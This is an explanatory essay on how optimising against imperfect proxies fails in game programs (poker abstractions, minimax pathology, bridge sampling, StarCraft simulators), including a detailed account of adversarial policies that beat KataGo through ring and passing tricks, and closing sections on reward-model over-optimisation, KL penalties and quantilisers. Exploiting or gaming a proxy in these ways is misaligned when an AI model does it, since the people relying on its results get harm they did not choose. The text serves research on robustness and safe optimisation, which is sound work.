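- Under both, a player learns only whether the shared card matches their own.
- In the **full game**, a player sees both cards.

The table gives the exploitability of player one's strategy in millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the 2-chip bet.

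| Player one's view | Opponent has JQ.K | Opponent has J.Q.K | Opponent has the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| JQ.K | 272.2 | 274.1 | 69.0 |
| J.Q.K | 401.3 | 359.9 | 55.2 |
| Full game | 348.9 | 491.0 | 0 |

When both players used JQ.K, player one's strategy could lose 272.2 millibets per hand, or about half a chip, to a perfectly informed opponent. Giving player one the full game while the opponent kept JQ.K raised this loss to 348.9. Programmers usually refine both players' views together, but moving both from JQ.K to J.Q.K also raised the loss, to 359.9.

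An abstract game can have many equilibria, some more exploitable than others, and part of the increase arose because the solver happened to return one of the more exploitable ones. Waugh and colleagues therefore also calculated the least exploitable equilibrium of each abstract game. When player one had the full game and the opponent had JQ.K, that equilibrium's exploitability was 290.3, still worse than 272.2.

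Adding bet sizes could also increase exploitability. In a no-limit version with 12 chips per player, exploitability was 238.0 millibets (thousandths of a chip) when the only bet either player could make was all their chips. It rose to 373.3 when both could also make a pot-sized bet, then fell to 94.0 when half-pot and double-pot bets were added.

### Why more options can hurt

Waugh and colleagues explain this with a much smaller game. Player one chooses A or B while the opponent chooses a, b, c or d, and player one receives these payoffs:

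| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, player one's best plan is to choose B eight times out of nine, which guarantees an average of 5⅓. Suppose an abstract game allows player one only B and the opponent only c. Player one has to choose B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If the programmer then adds A to the abstract game, the solver always chooses A, because it earns 8 against c. But in the full game the opponent can answer with d, and A then earns nothing, so adding A has raised exploitability from ⅓ to 5⅓.

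The solver maximises player one's worst result against the opponent strategies in the abstract game. This proxy is never lower than the worst result against all the opponent's strategies, because removing some of the opponent's moves can't make player one's worst result worse. When player one gets more strategies but the opponent doesn't, the solver has more candidates to choose from and may find one whose proxy value is far too high.

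Giving the opponent an extra move makes the proxy more accurate but can lead to a worse strategy. If the opponent has only a and b, any strategy in which player one plays B at least ⅝ of the time is an equilibrium strategy, and it guarantees at least 3.75 in the full game. Adding c makes B less attractive, and its equilibrium share falls to 6/11. That guarantees only 3.27 in the full game, because the proxy still lacks d, the move that punishes A.

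### When refinement is safe

Refining player one's view cannot raise exploitability if the opponent has the full game. Waugh and colleagues' proof takes a few lines. Let S be the set of strategies that player one can use in the coarser abstraction and S′ the set for the finer one. S′ contains all of S, because a player who can tell two hands apart may still play them alike. By the minimax theorem, player one's equilibrium strategy in either game is the available strategy with the best worst result. Therefore

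v − exploitability in the finer game

= max over σ in S′ of min over τ of u(σ, τ)

≥ max over σ in S of min over τ of u(σ, τ)

= v − exploitability in the coarser game

The inequality holds because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the maximum over any of its subsets. The minimum covers every strategy that a real opponent could use, so the solver optimises the true worst case. If the opponent were simplified, the minimum would cover fewer strategies, and the two equalities would no longer hold.

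The values in the last column of the Leduc table fall steadily, as the theorem requires. Waugh and colleagues also solved a game in which player one learned only whether the shared card made a pair, while the opponent had the full game. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 219.3, lower than that of any strategy in the table's first two columns. In this game, modelling the opponent properly reduced exploitability more than letting player one see the cards.

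### Overfitting to the abstract game

For years nobody could tell whether the same thing happened in Texas hold'em, because measuring exploitability requires computing a best response in the full game. Even the limit version has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states, which would take a program about ten years to examine at three billion a second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced the work to 76 processor-days. Much of the saving came from organising the calculation by what both players can see, so that one pass covers all the private hands a player might hold.

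Exploitability is measured here in milli-big-blinds per game (mbb), thousandths of the larger forced bet that starts each hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb. Seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition had exploitabilities between 135 and 422 mbb.

Many poker programs use *counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR, to solve the abstract game. CFR makes two strategies play each other repeatedly. At each decision it calculates how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, adds this to the action's running total, called regret, and plays actions in proportion to their positive regret. The average of its strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium of the abstract game.

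Johanson and colleagues found that as CFR continued, exploitability kept falling in the abstract game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. They compared this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

An exact solution of the abstract game has no special merit in the full game. A strategy computed with deliberately distorted payoffs, which gave the winner of each hand a 4% bonus, was slightly less exploitable under the real payoffs than one computed without the bonus (261 mbb versus 267).

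The theorem suggests giving the opponent the full game, but storing the opponent's part of the CFR calculation would take about 140 terabytes of memory. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) avoids this with an algorithm called CFR-BR. The program uses CFR to learn a strategy within the abstraction. Its opponent plays a best response in the full game, which the algorithm recalculates as the program's strategy changes.

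Computing a complete best response each time would be too slow, so CFR-BR samples the early shared cards, computes a best response only for the part of the game that follows them, and then discards that response. In the small part of the game before the sampled cards, the opponent learns by CFR. When the sample covered the first two rounds of shared cards, the opponent needed only about 1 gigabyte of memory.

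| Card abstraction | Lowest exploitability with CFR | Final exploitability with CFR | Exploitability with CFR-BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups | 277 mbb | 305 mbb | 93 mbb |
| 9,000 groups | 241 mbb | 289 mbb | 61 mbb |

The two abstract games were almost the same size, because the one with 9,000 groups lets players forget earlier groupings. CFR's reversal was modest, raising exploitability by 10% in one case and 20% in the other. Stopping CFR when exploitability was lowest would have avoided this increase, but its strategies would still have been three to four times as exploitable as those from CFR-BR. With 10 groups, about 70% of the final exploitability came from simplifying the opponent, and at most the remaining 30% came from the coarse grouping of the program's own cards.

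CFR-BR also improved on a much larger competition strategy, Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's 2011 entry. Hyperborean had been the least exploitable known strategy for limit hold'em, at 104.4 mbb. CFR-BR found a strategy in the same abstraction with an exploitability of 41.2 mbb.

### Finer abstractions in full-size poker

Larger abstractions could still help despite overfitting. In their 2011 experiments, Johanson and colleagues tested four ways of grouping hands in limit hold'em, and larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies with all four. The University of Alberta's competition programs also became steadily less exploitable between 2007 and 2010 as their abstractions grew. In all these cases, however, the programmers had refined the abstraction for both players together.

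Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014), in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, varied the two views separately. They divided hands into 5, 8 or 12 groups, then split each group the same way again in every later round. CFR produced the strategies in the first three columns below, and CFR-BR produced those in the last column. All figures are exploitabilities in mbb.

| Program's groups | Opponent has 5 | Opponent has 8 | Opponent has 12 | Opponent has the full game |
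|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 317 | 283 | 234 | 122 |
| 8 | 380 | 313 | 256 | 101 |
| 12 | 436 | 379 | 289 | 87 |

Refining both views together reduced exploitability from 317 to 313 and then to 289. Refining only the program's own view increased exploitability whenever the opponent was simplified, as it often did in Leduc. The pattern is very regular, although these are not strict refinements, because the 12 groups don't subdivide the 5 or the 8. Going from 5 groups to 12 for both players removed 9% of the exploitability and took about 34 times as much memory. Giving the opponent the full game instead removed 61% and took only about eight times as much.

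But a less exploitable strategy doesn't necessarily win more. The most exploitable strategy in the table, with 12 groups against an opponent with 5, had the best average result against the nine CFR strategies, winning 19 mbb per game. The least exploitable one lost 11.5 on average and even lost slightly to the strategy with 5 groups for both players. Similarly, Johanson and colleagues' CFR-BR strategies lost 17 to 26 mbb per game to CFR strategies from the same abstraction.

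The solver had computed the winning strategy against opponents with a coarse view of their cards, and most of the opponents it actually faced had a fairly coarse view too. A simplified opponent may therefore be a good proxy if the goal is to win a tournament against similar programs, but it is a poor one if somebody may study the program and look for its weaknesses.

### Bets outside the abstraction

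In no-limit poker, an opponent can leave the abstract game by betting an amount it doesn't contain. The program needs a *translation rule* to treat the bet as one in the abstract game. *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) gives an example in which the pot is 5,000 chips and each player has 17,500 left. The abstract game allows bets of 5,000 and 17,500, but the opponent bets 10,000.

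The simplest rule picks the nearest known bet, so the program treats bets below 11,250 as 5,000 and bets above it as 17,500. To see how an opponent can profit, suppose this is the last bet of the hand and the opponent holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. If the bet is x times the pot and the program calls with probability c, a bluff wins the pot with probability 1 − c and loses x times the pot with probability c. Bluffing breaks even when c = 1/(1 + x), so a program in equilibrium calls a pot-sized bet half the time and a bet of 17,500 about 22% of the time.

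| Opponent's bet | Program treats it as | Program calls | Equilibrium rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 31% |
| 11,500 | 17,500 | 22% | 30% |

An opponent who bets 11,000 with an unbeatable hand collects an average of 5,500 chips from the program's calls, compared with about 3,400 if the program called at the equilibrium rate. Betting 11,500 with a worthless hand makes an average profit of about 1,300, when a bluff should gain nothing. The opponent needs to know only the bet size at which the program switches from one reading of the bet to the other.

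*Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* (Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, 2009) showed that translating an opponent's bet to the nearest bet in the simplified game can make a program very exploitable. The paper proposed choosing between the known bets at random, with probabilities based on each one's similarity to the real bet, and found that this made the program much less exploitable.

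Several such rules followed, including one from Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, which appeared in 2013. If A and B are the known bets on either side of a bet x, all measured in pots, the program treats x as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

For the bet of 10,000, A is 1, B is 3.5 and x is 2, so f = (1.5 × 2)/(2.5 × 3) = 0.4. The program treats the bet as 5,000 with probability 40% and as 17,500 with probability 60%. It therefore calls 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 22.2% = 33.3% of the time, which is the equilibrium rate of 1/(1 + 2). In this simplified last round, the formula gives the equilibrium rate for every bet between A and B, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing an unusual size. Sandholm reports that most leading competition teams adopted the rule.

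Even with a good translation rule, the program will have the wrong pot and stack sizes if the hand continues. Suppose it treats the 10,000 bet as 5,000 and calls. It then plays as if the pot held 15,000 chips and each player had 12,500 left, when the pot actually holds 25,000 and each player has 7,500. It will probably bluff too often, because an opponent who can win such a large pot with a small call has good reason to call.

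### What local best response found

No-limit hold'em is too large for anyone to compute an exact best response, even with the faster method. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling therefore developed *local best response*, described in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016). It uses a poker program's known strategy to work out which hands the program is likely to hold. At each turn, it picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again. A true best response would win at least as much, so local best response's winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

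Lisý and Bowling tested several programs, including those that came second and third in the 2016 competition. All were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, who loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. Those that used card abstraction lost more than 3 big blinds per hand. A program that doesn't merge hands has room for very few bet sizes, and opponents can exploit those heavily instead. These programs were strong by the standards of their competition, where opponents had little chance to study them this way.

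### Solving the rest of the hand during play

A program can reduce both problems by waiting until it knows the cards on the table and the bets so far, then solving only the rest of the hand. Ganzfried and Sandholm did this for the last betting round. Their program played its original strategy in the earlier rounds and used Bayes' rule to calculate from that strategy which hands each player was likely to hold. It then built a new abstract game with finer groups and the actual pot size, and solved it while the hand was in progress. This made the program significantly stronger against the best entrants of the 2013 competition.

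The method can also fail badly, because it estimates the opponent's likely hands from an assumption about how the opponent has played so far. Ganzfried and Sandholm illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in which player one moves first and player two replies without seeing the move. Suppose player two solves only the second half of the game and assumes that player one chose each move a third of the time. Every reply then averages zero, so "always rock" is an exact equilibrium strategy for the remaining game, and a solver may return it. But it loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper, which makes it as exploitable as any strategy can be.

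Ganzfried and Sandholm prove that solving part of a game separately does little damage if every strategy that is highly exploitable in the full game is also highly exploitable within that part. Rock-paper-scissors fails this condition when the part being solved is player two's move, because player one has no moves left.

Later methods require that the opponent could not have gained by playing differently earlier. In rock-paper-scissors, this means none of player one's three moves may average more than zero, and only an equal mixture of the three replies satisfies that. DeepStack and Libratus, the programs that beat professional players at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2016 and 2017, both used constraints of this kind. They could also include an opponent's exact bet in the game they were about to solve, so they needed translation much less. DeepStack looked only a few actions ahead and used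 a neural network to estimate the value of the positions it reached, so its play depended on the accuracy of those estimates.

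## Game search with approximate evaluations, and opponents who find the errors

Chess programs used limited lookahead, DeepStack's method, long before poker programs did. They build a tree of moves to some depth and score the positions at the end with an *evaluation function*, which gives a quick score for a position. *Minimax* search then works backwards, giving each position the score of the successor that is best for the program if it is the program's turn, or worst for the program if it is the opponent's.

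The evaluation function is a proxy for the result of perfect play, and minimax optimises that proxy. Suppose a player has ten moves, all of them losing, and the evaluation function wrongly scores each resulting position as a win with an independent probability of 10%. All ten scores are right 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the search wrongly scores the player's current position as a win the other 65% of the time. The best-scoring project in a company is overrated for the same reason, but a game search repeats the selection at every level of the tree.

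### When looking further ahead makes play worse

In an invented game, every position offers ten moves. If the player to move is winning, exactly one of them keeps the win, and the evaluation function misjudges 10% of positions at random. Let a be the chance that a lost position looks won, and b the chance that a won position looks lost. Searching one move deeper changes them to

a_new = 1 − (1 − b)¹⁰

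b_new = a × (1 − b)⁹

A lost position looks won if the search misjudges at least one of its ten moves, all of which actually lose. A won position looks lost only if the search misjudges the one winning move and correctly rejects the other nine. In the table, the program chooses at random between moves that look equally good.

| Moves searched | Lost position looks won | Won position looks lost | Program finds the winning move |
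|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 4% | 59% |
| 2 | 33% | 46% | 34% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 4 | 1% | 99% | 10% |

With four moves of search, the program does no better than choosing moves at random, because nearly every position looks lost for the player whose turn it is, even when it isn't lost. Search depth is the optimisation pressure here, and increasing it makes play worse. Game researchers call this *minimax pathology*, and Beal, Nau and Pearl studied it in artificial games in the early 1980s.

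Chess programs, however, became stronger as faster computers let them search deeper. *Research Re* (2024), a thesis on game-tree search, cites several studies that found a strong link between deeper search and better play. It also warns that minimax works poorly if a position's value is only weakly related to the values of the positions that follow it.

According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nau and his co-authors reconciled the competing explanations in 2010. They found that pathology was worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between the values of nearby positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct scores. Chess has many moves per position, but one move usually changes little. A player who is a queen ahead normally has several winning moves, so misjudging one of them matters little. The evaluation function also tends to make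 the same errors on nearby positions. If the evaluation function in the invented game misjudged either all ten successors or none, a lost position would look won only 10% of the time. Nau and his co-authors did find pathology in some parts of chess and some versions of the board game kalah.

Evaluation also tends to become easier as a game nears its end. If the error rate in the invented game fell from 10% to 4% one move later, a two-move search would find the winning move 61% of the time, slightly more often than the one-move search. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a paper that dates from the 1980s, Abramson (2013) ran the same program with two evaluation functions, one that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree and another that recognised them at various levels. Only the first produced pathology. A recognised win has no evaluation error, so a deeper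 search that finds more of them optimises a more accurate proxy.

### The horizon effect

A search that stops at a fixed depth doesn't account for anything that happens later, so it can choose moves that only postpone a loss. Suppose a chess program searches six moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and its trapped bishop will be captured on the sixth. A bishop is worth about three pawns, so the program scores this line as −3. If it first offers a pawn that the opponent has to take, the bishop is captured on the eighth move, beyond the end of the search. The program scores that line as −1 and therefore gives up the pawn. It still loses the bishop, so it ends up losing the equivalent of four pawns instead of three.

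Programmers call this the *horizon effect*. The program can cause the error by choosing any delaying move, so the error is not random. The program may give away a second pawn on its next turn for the same reason. One common remedy is to search past the usual depth wherever a capture or check is pending. This catches immediate threats but can miss slower ones.

### Hidden cards that the search treats as known

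Bridge programs face another problem, because they can't see the other players' cards. A popular method called *perfect information Monte Carlo* deals the unseen cards at random many times, in ways that fit the bidding and play so far. It solves each deal as if everybody could see every card, and chooses the play with the best average result.

In a simplified example, one of two opponents holds a queen, and each is equally likely to have it. The player can make a safe play, which scores 7 points, or wait and guess later who has the queen, which scores 10 if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong.

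| Plan | Queen on the left | Queen on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Wait, then guess left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Wait, then guess right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Wait, as the program scores it | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The program recommends waiting because it finds a winning continuation in every sampled deal. But the continuation is different in each, and the real player won't know which deal he is in. Ian Frank and David Basin, who analysed the method in the 1990s, called this error *strategy fusion*, because the program fuses two incompatible plans into one. The score it calculates is the average of the best results, which is never lower than the best average result:

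average over deals of (best score in that deal) ≥ best plan's (average score over all deals)

Sampling more deals leaves the error at 5 points, because the search fits a separate plan to each deal. When a designer instead fits one policy to a finite set of scenarios, the overestimate shrinks as the set grows. The program also assigns no value to gathering information. *GIB* (2011), which describes a bridge program of this kind, notes that the method assumes the missing information will be available by the next decision.

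The second fault Frank and Basin identified is *non-locality*. An opponent who knows his own cards steers the game towards positions that suit his hand, so the position reached is evidence about what he holds. If playing the ace would have won the hand at once and he didn't play it, he probably doesn't have it. A program that still deals him the ace half the time will plan for the wrong hands.

Despite these faults, GIB played its cards at roughly the level of a human expert. *Optimizing αμ* (2021) credits Long and colleagues with analysing why the method succeeds in trick-taking games. Their 2010 experiments with artificial game trees suggested that it works well when play soon reveals the hidden information and the last few moves seldom change the result. Bridge players reveal a card at every turn, so the assumption that all the cards are known becomes more accurate as the hand continues.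 In poker, by contrast, a player who folds may never show his cards, and bluffing depends on keeping them hidden.

*Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) reduces strategy fusion by making the program delay treating the cards as known. In the queen example, a delay of one decision forces the program to make the same guess in every deal, so waiting scores 5 and the program plays safe. The largest gains came in games where strategy fusion mattered most. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) addresses both faults with a search that gives perfect information only to the opponents. This assumption is cautious, like giving a poker program's opponent the full game.

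### Simulated battles

In real-time strategy games such as *StarCraft*, players command dozens of units at once and don't take turns. A program that plans a battle by search has to simulate it thousands of times, and the game itself is too slow for that. In 2012, David Churchill, Abdallah Saffidine and Michael Buro ran their search on a simplified combat model instead, and many later programs have used SparCraft, a simulator from the same research.

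SparCraft copies each unit's hit points and other properties exactly. According to *Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016), building it took extensive frame-by-frame observation of *StarCraft* units, and it is extremely accurate for small fights. But it leaves out spell casters, transports and collisions between units. *Asymmetric Action Abstractions for Multi-Unit Control in Adversarial Real-Time Games* (2017) adds that SparCraft ignores acceleration and the "fog of war", which hides enemy units that are out of sight.

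Ignoring collisions causes larger errors in large battles. Suppose 20 swordsmen attack one enemy, but only six can fit around it in the real game. A simulator without collisions lets all 20 strike at once, which more than triples the damage. A search using this simulator would favour crowded attacks that would jam in the real game, although tests on small fights would have shown hardly any error.

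The 2017 paper used SparCraft both to plan and to judge the results, in matches with 6 to 56 units per side. This is a fair way to compare search methods, but a plan that exploited SparCraft's lack of collisions would have kept its full score, so the results don't measure how much would be lost in *StarCraft*. *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (Helmke, Kreymer and Wiegand, 2014) found that an even simpler model, which needs little computation, could predict many battles accurately if nobody controlled the units individually. A combat search adds individual control, so this finding gives little support for using such a model in the search.

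### The attacks on KataGo

In all these cases the program's own search finds the errors, but in a competitive game the opponent can search for them too. The clearest evidence comes from Go, in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a *Monte Carlo tree search* uses these outputs to explore promising lines. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined for each move.

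Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position and get the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it started to win, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search.

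The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used about 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. It tricked KataGo into passing too early. The game ended when both sides passed, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones could stop a large area from counting as KataGo's territory. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played.

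They repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains that the new adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, but its estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% until a move before the capture.

| KataGo's search, in visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
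|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the overall decline is clear. More search helped KataGo but did not make it safe. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on a good home computer. KataGo already plays much better than any human at 4,096 visits.

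Search corrects an evaluation error only if it reaches positions that the program evaluates more accurately. KataGo misjudged the ring at almost every stage, so most of the lines it explored probably ended in positions it misjudged in the same way. Errors shared by related positions help protect chess programs from minimax pathology, but they also limit how much a deeper search can correct.

Most amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. Its training used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's. Without further training, it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

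People could learn the attack as well. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

### Why self-play left the weakness in place

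Self-play left KataGo with such weaknesses, even though it always provides an equally strong opponent and, in an idealised form, converges to an equilibrium that nobody can exploit. KataGo trained on positions from games against itself, where rings of this kind are rare. In a comment on the forum version of *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attacks, KataGo's developer explains that the network doesn't carry over enough of what it learns about ordinary capturing fights to fights involving a ring.

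This is again the difference between average accuracy and accuracy on the cases a search reaches. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) makes this distinction for game programs by defining superhuman play as getting better results than people or strong programs, and perfect play as choosing an optimal move in every legal position. A program can win nearly all its games and still fail in positions that its usual opponents never create.

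### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions with a ring in progress. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a newer network using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the attack.

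Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own training on selected positions, which had continued and expanded. The second was *iterated adversarial training*, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo, over nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might cause trouble with large rings.

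| Defence | New attack | KataGo's or the new program's visits | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Selected positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Selected positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
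| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against at least one newly trained adversary, but the defences gave some protection. The separate adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when its victim had 4,096 visits. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), the attack in the second row won 27% of games instead of 65% when KataGo had 65,536 visits. The final adversary of the nine rounds needed 26% as much computing as its victim had used in training, and the separate adversary needed less than 5%.

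The vision transformer experiment rules out convolution as the sole cause of the vulnerability, although the transformer program was weaker than KataGo and needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely remaining cause.

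In the gift attack, KataGo let the adversary capture two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. A reader of the forum post suspected a horizon effect. KataGo's developer disagreed, because the loss was only two or three moves away. He found that changing the repetition rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions, and guessed that it had learned to ignore a rule that almost never matters. Extra search corrected this error more easily than the errors about rings, because it had to look only a few moves ahead.

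Rings are harder to eliminate because they vary so much in size, in the shape of the group inside, and in how close each group is to capture. A person would defend against them all in much the same way, but KataGo's developer expects each adversary to find only one or two of the weaknesses and miss many others. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence, so the defender had few examples to train on for the amount of computing used.

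Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more encouraging result with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They took 24 positions from the original adversary's games, all already containing a ring, and had the adversary play 30 games from each position. The adversary won 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. Both networks had learned from human games instead of self-play. Nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network, so the result is evidence only about a fixed attack, which the earlier defences had also stopped.

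KataGo adopted a transformer design in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary play, where KataGo was already far better than its adversaries when it lost to them.

Two events that summer show how much the two kinds of strength differ. In July, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had studied the program for months and won the deciding game by playing for territory, but still doubted that he could beat it consistently with two stones. In August, 凤凰网科技's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported a livestream in which the former world number one Ke Jie said that people could now give the best programs a nine-stone head start and still beat them by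 making messy, apparently senseless moves. His description resembles the ring attack, but the report doesn't clearly separate AlphaGo from current programs, and a livestream remark is weak evidence about any particular program.

### What an adaptive opponent adds

A robot with a weakness that appears in one situation in 10,000 will usually meet that situation about once in 10,000 tries, but an opponent can make it come up much more often.

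Suppose a game program loses to one of 10,000 possible plans and beats the rest. It wins 99.99% of its games against opponents who choose plans at random. But an opponent with a copy of the program can try every plan beforehand, find the one that wins, and use it in every game that counts. The program's average record doesn't reflect this risk, because it measures only how often opponents happened to find the weakness.

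Real attackers don't have to try every plan. Wang and colleagues' adversary learned first from victims that were easy to beat, so each partial success guided the next attempt. Attackers also don't always need access to the program they target, as the wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo show.

The adversary's results set a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If the players take each colour equally often, an equilibrium strategy wins at least half the games on average. KataGo won under 3% at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. As with local best response in poker, a failed attack would have shown much less, because a stronger attack might still exist.

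All of this depends on the victim repeating its mistake. A person who loses to a strange trick will probably be more careful next time, but KataGo's weights stay the same between games, so the same trick keeps working. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while adversaries are still learning to exploit it. The program would then have changed by the time an attack was ready, but the defender would have to find and correct weaknesses at least as fast as attackers found new ones.

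## Limiting how far the optimiser goes

Correcting KataGo's errors one at a time was slow, and attackers kept finding more. A designer can instead leave the proxy unchanged and restrict the search so that it is less likely to reach the errors. The designer then doesn't need to know what the errors are, but does need some idea of where the proxy is reliable, which is usually close to the data or to the behaviour of a trusted policy.

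### Stopping early and KL penalties

The simplest restriction is to stop optimising before the true score falls. This works if the optimiser reaches good policies before bad ones and someone can tell when the true score has peaked. In the reward-model experiments, the gold score usually rose before it fell. Finding the peak is harder, because it requires either true scores or, for Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, a reliable upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

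A KL penalty leaves the policy free to depart from the original model where the reward gain is largest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues trained a language model with several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty gave no measurable gain in gold score over stopping an unpenalised run at the same KL divergence. At that divergence it raised only the proxy score, which made the overestimate larger.

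Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

When rewards are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty also permits the rare but extreme hacks described earlier.

### Quantilisers

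Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a restriction with a guarantee. A *quantiliser* starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the actions' original probabilities.

Let D(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantiliser's. Actions outside the top fraction get probability zero, and the others become 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that an action does, and harm is never negative, then

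Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

A quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, where q is the top-scoring fraction of that distribution it samples from. For q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. Suppose the trusted distribution is what people do, and people cause a £1 million accident once in a million decisions. Their expected harm is £1 per decision, and the quantiliser's is at most £100. It reaches that limit if every action that causes the accident scores in the top 1%.

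The bound covers every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score. A rule that made some action more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action. Within that cap, a rule maximises its expected proxy score by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as possible.

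Best-of-n sampling satisfies a similar bound, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. But that limit rises with a larger search, while a quantiliser's stays fixed however many actions it samples. In the earlier simulator, where a bug affected one option in a thousand, picking the top score from 10,000 options yielded a true value of about zero. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would pick an option affected by the bug about a tenth of the time, and the average true value of its choices would be about 2.4. With q = 0.001, it would pick an affected option almost every time.

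### When the quantiliser's guarantee fails

The guarantee limits harm, but the designer also wants a good result. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the true reward into the proxy and a hidden part that the proxy omits. If the hidden part is never positive, and averages −k under the trusted distribution, the quantiliser's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. In this example the proxy scores are standard normal and k is 0.1:

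| q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −7.33 |

If k were 0.001 instead, q = 0.01 would guarantee 2.57. Choosing q well therefore requires an estimate of how much hidden harm the trusted behaviour does.

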